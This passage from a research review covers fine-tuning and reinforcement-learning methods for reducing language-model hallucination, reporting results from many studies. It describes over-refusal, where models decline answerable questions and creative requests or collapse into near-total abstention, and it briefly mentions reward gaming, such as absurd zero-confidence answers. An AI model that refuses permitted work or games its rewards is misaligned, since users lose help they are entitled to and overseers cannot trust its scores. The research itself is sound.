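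| LoRA (train a small set of added weights) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented nearly all the forgetting, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. It still learned the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training examples. This method suits a developer who only wants to change how a model responds, but it would be useless for teaching a model about a company's new products.

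Freezing weights protects old facts simply by stopping the model from learning new ones. When the researchers trained smaller groups of weights, the groups that learned more new facts generally also forgot more old ones. Which weights to freeze may depend on the model. The researchers report that training all the attention weights still caused forgetting in the larger models, so they had to train only one of the four matrices in each attention layer.

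### Self-distillation

*Self-distillation* lets a model learn new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the form of the task.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's predictions move away from the teacher's.

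The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_task + λ × L_distill.

L_task is the ordinary loss on the example answers. The penalty is

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × KL(teacher ‖ model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The temperature τ controls how sharply both sets of probabilities favour the likeliest tokens. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

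With this penalty, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, about one point less than with ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on held-out facts finished at 90.8%, about 2 points below the 93% peak, compared with a 15-point drop under ordinary SFT. That is still 5 points below the model trained only on known facts, so self-distillation removes most but not all of the forgetting. In the two larger models, it prevented about 80% of the loss.

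None of the methods that limit changes to the weights worked nearly as well as self-distillation. They limit all changes alike, whereas self-distillation limits changes to the model's answers. Its penalty matters most for answers to which the teacher gives high probability. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

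Changes inside the model also fit the interference explanation. During the first pass, the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% in every condition. The shift then grew to 11% with ordinary SFT on name-like places, but stayed at about 5% with self-distillation and with ordinary SFT on random identifiers.

The method takes extra memory and computing time because the teacher also has to process every training batch. The developer has to choose both the strength of the penalty and the teacher. A stronger penalty protects more old facts but slows the learning of new ones. When the researchers used the base model from before the first pass on known facts as the teacher, the model learned more slowly and retained less than with any later teacher.

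### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning data does not consist of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They tested its factual knowledge with 229 questions that the base model had answered reliably. To measure response quality, they gave it 200 instructions and had another model compare its replies with reference replies.

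| Method | Replies preferred to the reference | Factual accuracy before training | Factual accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

The base model's replies won 38.8% of the comparisons, so all three methods improved its replies. Self-distillation scored 5.7 points higher than ordinary SFT on factual accuracy, a difference of 13 questions. Its 1.8-point lead on response quality means little, because the base model's score varied by 2 points between runs.

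The paper reports larger losses, 7.4 points for ordinary SFT and 1.7 for self-distillation, because it measures from the highest accuracy in any of the three runs. Ordinary SFT reached that peak, 86.9%, after its third pass, and stopping there would have preserved more facts than either repair did. Measured from its own starting point, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about six questions. The Alpaca test suggests that realistic data can cause forgetting, though much less than 8,000 unknown facts do, and that stopping early may be enough.

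### Overconfidence and early damage

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied forgetting in models that they trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The standard model had only 44 million weights. It first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall, without linking any of them to individuals. At this stage, its predicted birthplaces for people who weren't in its training data matched how common each place was. When it started to learn facts about individuals, it became overconfident about those unfamiliar people and favoured particular wrong birthplaces, though with less confidence than it had in facts it had learned.

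The training data may be part of the cause. Everyone in it appeared many times, so once the model had learned about these people, nothing in training penalised it for being overconfident about people it hadn't seen. Real text, by contrast, keeps introducing new people.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within about a hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, so stopping early would not have helped. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the harm came late. One likely reason is that Zucchet and colleagues trained only on new people, while most of the other training sets also contained known facts. Mixing old biographies back in reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early drop.

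Fine-tuning could safely improve the model's accuracy on facts it had already partly learned. In another run, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned it on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining. Its accuracy on this group rose from around 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse.

### Ending with known facts

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested a simpler repair called *KnownPatch*, which puts some facts the model has already learned at the end of fine-tuning. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They then pretrained Qwen 2.5-1.5B further on 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to it.

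Without the repair, unknown facts reduced accuracy most on questions of the same kind. When all the birth years in the fine-tuning data were unknown, accuracy on birth years the model had learned earlier fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on universities fell only from 44.2% to 43.0%. Even a few unknown birth years reduced accuracy a lot if the data contained no known ones.

The harm also spread more easily between questions with similar wording. In tests with reasoning questions, training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on questions that used similar words but had a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning but used different words. The results with invented places were similar, except that the names were alike instead of the questions.

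To test KnownPatch, the researchers fine-tuned the model on unknown facts of every kind and then on a small set of known ones. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last, the model did almost as well on the invented people as one trained only on known facts, and slightly better on questions about the real world. Even when known facts made up only 5%, putting them last worked much better than random order. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that were missing from the final set.

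KnownPatch is easier to apply than self-distillation because it needs no second model and no change to the loss. However, these tests measured only how well the model kept its old facts, not how many of the new ones it retained after the final stage. A developer who wants to teach new facts would have to check that.

The two studies of invented people reached different conclusions about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Keeping the output of the attention layers close to its original state reduced the harm on the most affected type of question. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed, and they reproduced the forgetting in a small network with no attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' results also suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward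 layers, since training only those layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Both findings could be right, because a change in one feed-forward layer changes the input to later attention layers.

### Errors that these repairs leave alone

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 32 billion weights. Its accuracy on the affected kind of question fell by 74% of its original value, so size alone does not seem to prevent the problem. But today's leading models are probably much larger, and none of these studies tested one.

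Nearly all the tests also used questions with short answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that filtering out unknown facts still needs testing on longer texts. A paragraph may contain both known and unknown claims, so a developer would have to check each claim or rewrite the paragraph to fit the model's existing knowledge.

A more basic limit is that Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Some of these errors may be failures to retrieve a fact that is still stored. The definition excludes errors about facts the base model never knew, such as the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data. Self-distillation is not designed to correct those errors and may preserve them. If the teacher confidently gives a wrong date, the penalty makes the new model more likely to keep giving it.

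## Fine-tuning a model to stay within what it knows

Self-distillation protects what the base model already knows, but it leaves in place the training examples that demand facts the model lacks. *Knowledge-aligned SFT* rewrites those examples so that they contain only claims the base model already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, describe a general procedure:

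1. Split each example answer into single claims.
2. Test whether the base model knows each claim.
3. Delete the unknown claims.
4. Have another model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer, or as a refusal if too little is left.
5. Fine-tune the base model on the rewritten answers.

Step 2 tests whether the base model knows a claim, not whether the claim is true. A developer who follows the procedure deletes a true claim if the model doesn't know it, and may keep a false one that the model believes.

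### Four ways to test what a model knows

Nobody can list the facts stored in a model's weights, so every version of step 2 is an approximation. The simplest of the four methods in use treats whatever the base model writes as known.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, developed this method after a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. Giving the model a search tool raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on biographies written with or without the tool, and tested it without the tool. Surprisingly, the share of correct claims was lower after training on the more accurate biographies (35.7%) than after training on the model's own unaided ones (37.9%). FLAME therefore replaces human answers to factual questions in the fine-tuning data with the base model's own, and keeps the human answers to requests such as stories. In a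 70-billion-weight model, this cut false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9.

A base model's own answers contain errors. *Evidence Rewrite*, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduce, uses another model to check each claim in those answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones.

*UNIT*, from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, starts from the human answer and measures the base model's confidence in each claim. At each word, a second model sorts the likeliest alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. Let r be the probability of the first group divided by the probability of both groups together. The uncertainty of the claim is

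1 − (the product of r over all its words).

Suppose a model assigns 10% probability to the number in a claim and 40% to numbers that contradict it. Then r is 0.2 for that word, and the claim's uncertainty is at least 0.8. UNIT labels the most uncertain quarter of the dataset's claims as unknown. It uses the same fraction for every model, so it would not keep more claims for a more knowledgeable model.

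The original version of UNIT leaves uncertain claims in the answer and trains the model to list them in a note at the end. These notes were barely better than guessing at separating false claims from true ones, with a balanced accuracy of 50.5–54.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%. Becker and colleagues tested a version that deletes the uncertain claims instead.

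The fourth method, *Recall Rewrite*, also starts from the human answer, but it questions the base model about each claim.

### One claim through Recall Rewrite

One of the human-written answers in the training data states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite tests this claim as follows:

1. An assistant model, GPT-5 mini, writes five differently worded questions about it, such as what percentage of the universe's matter is dark.
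2. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers.
3. GPT-5 mini marks each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.

All ten answers gave 27%, roughly dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. So all five questions produced contradictions, and GPT-5 mini deleted the claim, although it is true. The rewritten answer still explains what dark matter is but gives no figure.

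The rule requires two supporting questions because the wording of one might give away the answer. It allows two contradicting questions because a vague question can have several right answers. The rule still makes mistakes. For example, the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania in 1596 failed because three questions each got one answer naming the wrong city, even though nine of the ten answers gave that year. About a fifth of the deleted claims had no contradicting answers.

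Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 question-and-answer pairs from Open Assistant, a public crowd-sourced collection. The method deleted about 8,200 of nearly 40,000 factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. Using GPT-5 mini cost $44, or about $13 per thousand examples, not counting the computing time for the base model's answers. They consider the method too expensive for very large datasets, but at this rate a million examples would cost about $13,000, which a large developer could afford.

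### Results on 500 biographies

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, on each version of the data. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table's counts of unsupported claims are estimates, calculated from the number and share of supported ones.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (estimate) | Supported share |
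|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT (uncertain claims deleted) | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed about half of the supported ones, and the model refused to write about half of the people. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and lost only 18 supported ones, with no more refusals than before. If removing hallucination means making fewer errors at equal coverage, UNIT comes closer, although Recall Rewrite removed a larger share of the unsupported claims.

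A second test covered 500 other subjects, ranging from computing to geography, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. UNIT again reduced unsupported claims, from about 2,460 to 1,880, and supported claims rose slightly, from 8,059 to 8,111. Recall Rewrite left about 1,160 unsupported claims and 6,157 supported ones. If each unsupported claim cancels one supported claim, Recall Rewrite does worse here than the original human answers. It beats UNIT only if each unsupported claim cancels more than about 2.7 supported ones. On the biographies, where the model knew much less, it beats UNIT if each unsupported claim cancels more than about 0.6 of a supported one.

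FLAME did not help in either test. Lin and colleagues had used a model with more than 17 times as many weights, and a small model's own answers may contain too many errors to be good training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also suggests that a model's own text needs filtering. Its researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three sets of biographies with similar numbers of claims:

- With human-written text, 54.9% of the claims in the model's new biographies were supported.
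- With the model's own text, cut down at random, the figure was 53.4%.
- With the model's own text, keeping only the claims that its internal activity suggested it believed, the figure was 76.6%.

The three versions abstained at similar rates, between 27% and 29%, so abstention does not explain the difference. The gains carried over between biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, though training on the same subject worked better.

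### Removal or abstention

Becker and colleagues also compared the biographies person by person to separate the effect of refusals from that of better answers. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 252 people. The standard model, trained on the original human answers, wrote biographies of 248 of them. Those biographies contained about 5,100 unsupported claims and 1,400 supported ones. Refusals therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsupported claims.

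For the remaining 248 people, whom both models wrote about, the average number of unsupported claims per biography fell from 15.6 to 8.0, and supported claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3. The supported share rose from about 49% to 56%. About 12 points of the 20-point rise in the table come from leaving out people the model knew little about, and only about 8 come from more accurate biographies of the same people. The rise in FActScore from 34.1 to 76.4 exaggerates the improvement further, because the researchers counted every refusal as fully supported.

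Most of the improvement therefore comes from abstention, but the model usually abstained where the standard model was mostly wrong. For 224 of the 248 people it declined to write about, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one refusal, on the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, replaced a biography that was mostly correct.

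Refusals were less selective in the second test, where they removed roughly as many supported claims as unsupported ones. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although the standard model had made 21 claims about it, all correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. In the training data, the rewriting step had replaced the answers to some such requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!", with refusals.

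Becker and colleagues conclude that the training makes the model guess less often about unfamiliar subjects, without making its guesses more reliable.

The pattern was similar in OLMo 3 7B, another open model. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in its biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

### Varying only the share of known claims

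The methods in the table differ in more than the claims they delete. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets that used the same questions and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied the share of the answers' factual claims that the base model knew, then repeated the biography test.

| Known share of factual claims | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
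|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This experiment is the best evidence that unknown claims in the training data cause hallucination in ordinary instruction-following, not just on the short questions used in earlier experiments. It also shows that examples of refusals are not enough. All three models were trained on 302 of them, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Half-unknown data was about as harmful as fully unknown data, so a developer who deletes only some of the unknown claims may gain little. However, the experiment used only one base model, and the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last.

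The number of refusals in the training data matters too. When the researchers kept Recall Rewrite's usual filter but cut the refusals from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT therefore seems to come from refusals in the training data.

### Training a model to answer "I don't know"

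An older method keeps the questions a model can't answer in the training data but changes the target replies. *R-Tuning* (2023) trained models to answer and then state whether they were certain. A variant replaced the answers to questions the model couldn't answer with refusals. Models trained this way refused nearly all unanswerable questions in tests, while models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely refused.

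Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that it matters which questions carry the refusals. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia:

- The version trained only on correct answers made more errors as the test questions became less familiar.
- The version trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more as the test questions became less familiar.
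- The version trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, attached to random questions, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

They argue that a model has little basis for learning the answers to individual unfamiliar questions, so it learns whichever response works best across all of them. They tested this with multiple-choice questions by making B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question. On unfamiliar test questions, the model tended to guess B or C. The same explanation fits the experiment with 302 refusals. If the other training answers contain facts the model doesn't know, it learns from them to respond to unfamiliar subjects with invented detail.

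### Over-refusal and new subjects

Refusal training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, partly because the labels go out of date. A developer tests the model before training and marks the questions it gets wrong, but fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well. The model's accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. If such questions are labelled "I don't know", training teaches the model to refuse them while it is becoming able to answer them.

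Some labels are also wrong from the start, because a model that guesses correctly appears to know the answer. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model could answer each question. Their method, GeoDe, discards the three-quarters of examples the classifier is least sure about. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on questions from TriviaQA and three other sets. The score in the table combines how well the model answers questions it knows with how well it abstains on the rest.

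| Test questions | Prompt to abstain, no training | Ordinary refusal training | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained on this type) | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

Models trained to abstain also did so on new subjects, but they became worse at giving useful answers. On search queries, ordinary refusal training raised the abstention part of the score from 56.3 to 78.1 and lowered the answering part from 61.4 to 47.0, so overall it was no better than a prompt.

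GeoDe's advantage also depends on the scoring rule. In another test, each question came with a passage that contained the answer. The untrained model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong, while the better of two GeoDe versions got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. An older method that used the same kind of classifier but discarded no examples got 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. GeoDe has the higher combined score, but subtracting one point for each error puts the older method ahead, 54.3 to 46.6.

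An and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples, and found that accuracy and hallucination both rose with the share of answered questions and fell with the share of "I don't know" responses. They infer that this kind of fine-tuning cannot eliminate hallucination and over-refusal at the same time. They tested models only up to 8 billion weights, and it is unclear whether larger models would do better. *R-Tuning* reports that larger models generally learn to refuse better, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. But the Llama models had received only their standard training, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

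Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and the order of the two kinds of refusal training seems to matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first and "I don't know" second lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Training in the reverse order avoided these losses. Later fine-tuning may also undo a model's training to say "I don't know", as the drop in abstention after reasoning training suggests.

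### Softer training on doubtful words

When only a few words in an answer are doubtful, deleting a claim or replacing the whole answer changes more than necessary. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves the example answers intact and weakens the training on particular words. It first labels the factual words in each answer and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the sentence's facts are poorly supported. A sentence also inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it directly depends on.

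Ordinary SFT raises the probability p of every word in the example. For a factual word in a sentence with risk R, PRISM adds the penalty

λ × R × −log(1 − p),

averaged over all factual words. The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident, and λ sets its overall strength. It applies only if two conditions hold. The word must already be the model's first choice, and it must remain so if its probability is reduced to p × (1 − R) and the difference is shared among the other words in proportion to their probabilities.

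Suppose the model gives the word in the training example a probability of 60% and the next most likely word 20%. With a risk of 0.2, the reduction would leave the first word at 48% and the second at 26%, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.5, the first would fall to 30% and the second would rise to 35%, so there is no penalty. The second condition keeps PRISM from pushing the model towards a different answer, but it can also exempt the riskiest words.

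PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 in Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, with no loss in average general ability. Of the four values of λ tried on Qwen3-4B, only 0.1 improved both the factual and general averages over ordinary SFT. The factual tests supplied the model with reference text, so we can learn little from them about whether PRISM reduces false claims made from memory.

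## Reinforcement learning that rewards admitting ignorance

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" using labels that go out of date as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no such labels, because it scores the answers the model gives during training. The developer needs questions with known answers and a checker, which may be a simple program or another language model. If the model usually gets a question wrong, its errors lower its scores.

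### Eight answers to one question

Most of the studies below use an RL algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doesn't change their signs.

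Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. If each wrong answer loses a point instead, the average is (2 − 5)/8, or −0.375.

| Answer | Advantage with rewards of 1 and 0 | Advantage with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
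| Right | +0.75 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.375 |

With the first reward, abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer, so training discourages both. With the second, abstaining scores 0.375 above the group average, so training makes it more likely.

If the model had given five right answers and two wrong ones, the average would be +0.375, and abstaining would score 0.375 below it. The second reward therefore encourages abstention only where wrong answers outnumber right ones, the same 50% threshold as on a test with a one-point penalty. As the model learns to answer a question, this reward encourages abstaining on it less and then starts to discourage it.

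### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the reward of 1, 0 and −1 in *TruthRL*, using a language model to check the answers. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages over the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
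| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, abstaining scored as zero (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The third and last rows are the best direct comparison of imitation with RL. The RL model was better at choosing when to abstain. Both models abstained on nearly half the questions, but for every 100 questions the RL model gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones.

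Per 100 questions, the model trained with TruthRL gave 5.7 fewer right answers than the one trained with RL that treats an abstention as an error, but also about 43 fewer wrong ones. In a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL reduced right answers from 22.7% before training to 18.6%, and wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

The result was better still for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%. But after TruthRL training, the smaller Llama was still wrong on about 40% of the answers it gave from memory.

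The Llama model trained with TruthRL also abstained sensibly in another subject, grade-school math. It declined 3% of the questions and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. The version fine-tuned on "I don't know" declined 91%.

Two further experiments suggest that scoring the model's current answers matters. In one, Wei and colleagues tested the model 256 times on each question before training, labelled the questions it never got right, and rewarded it for abstaining on those. This did not improve TruthRL, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model changed. In the other, they trained the model on preference pairs with DPO. With documents to consult, the model was wrong on 51.1% of questions after DPO and 18.8% after TruthRL. Refreshing the pairs lowered DPO's error rate to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

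The checker matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Such a program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, so the model gets less reward for answering than it should.

### When a model stops answering

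This kind of collapse can happen even with an accurate checker. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

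Let P be the model's probability of answering, and v the internal score that determines it, so that P = 1/(1 + e^−v). Training changes v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × [G − β(v − v₀)].

G is the average number of points the model gains by answering. The second term is an anchor that pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with strength β. Developers often include such an anchor to keep a model from changing too much during training. P(1 − P) multiplies both terms, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push to start again from either the reward or the anchor.

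The model uses the same weights for all questions, so training it to decline the hard ones, where answering loses points, also makes it decline the easy ones. Che and colleagues confirmed this by removing the reward signal from the hard questions, after which the model kept answering the easy ones. A model with 7 billion weights began declining nearly all questions just as fast, continued to do so for about 6,000 steps, and then largely recovered.

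GRPO can also cancel the effect of a penalty's size. If seven of eight answers are abstentions and one is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is one point or nine. A developer might set a nine-point penalty so that the model answers only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, but once the model abstains most of the time, training in effect uses a 50% threshold.

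TruthRL may have avoided the collapse because answering earned a positive reward on average. Before TruthRL training, the Llama model got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong when given documents. Che and colleagues, by contrast, built their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and their model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Their experiments show that collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen in a developer's normal training.

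Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Every run that skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning stage or used the published learning rate ended in refusals.

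Some researchers adjust the reward during training to prevent excessive abstention. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), designed for models that search for information, gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to get right, and reduces that reward if the model starts abstaining too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But according to *KARL* (2026), models trained with existing abstention rewards are still prone to refusing too much and losing accuracy.

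### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term penalizes the gap between the confidence and the outcome.

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

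p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last expression is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance, the averages are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 90% | −0.27 |
| 100% | −0.40 |

An honest model's average reward is p², so it also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other calibration rewards lack this property. With the squared penalty alone, as with calibration error, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, has a similar flaw even when right answers earn an extra point. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then average about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence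 would score zero.

The confidence reward is closely related to the reward for abstention. If a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns nothing, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For a model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t, the average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, exactly half the confidence rewards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a confidence reward in this way. Training for honest confidence therefore amounts to training for every possible penalty at once, and whoever deploys the model can choose the threshold later.

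Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
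|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On other subjects, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, though this was less than half the error of the model rewarded only for correctness. Prompting the ordinary RL model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

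A model with a good average can still be poor at picking out its own errors. In random pairs of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the model gave the right answer higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user who accepts only confident answers would still see many errors and lose many correct answers.

The reward also rises little when the model improves on hard questions. An honest model earns p², where p is its chance of being right, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight. They doubled its weight, had the model answer every question during training, and applied a confidence threshold only afterwards. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43%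 to 69%. An added layer estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models tend to state a narrow range of confidence values, which leaves RL few other values to reward. It proposes using SFT before RL to teach a wider range, with targets based on the model's own success rate. However, when Damani and colleagues added an SFT stage before RL on math, calibration improved but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

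Researchers disagree about how much a confidence reward lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for correctness and calibration together noticeably reduces performance, in contrast to the small loss on HotpotQA. Other researchers state the required confidence in the prompt and train the model to abstain when its confidence falls short. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt at this failed to teach the model to behave differently for different targets, and proposes a method meant to correct that.

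### Long answers and how models game the reward

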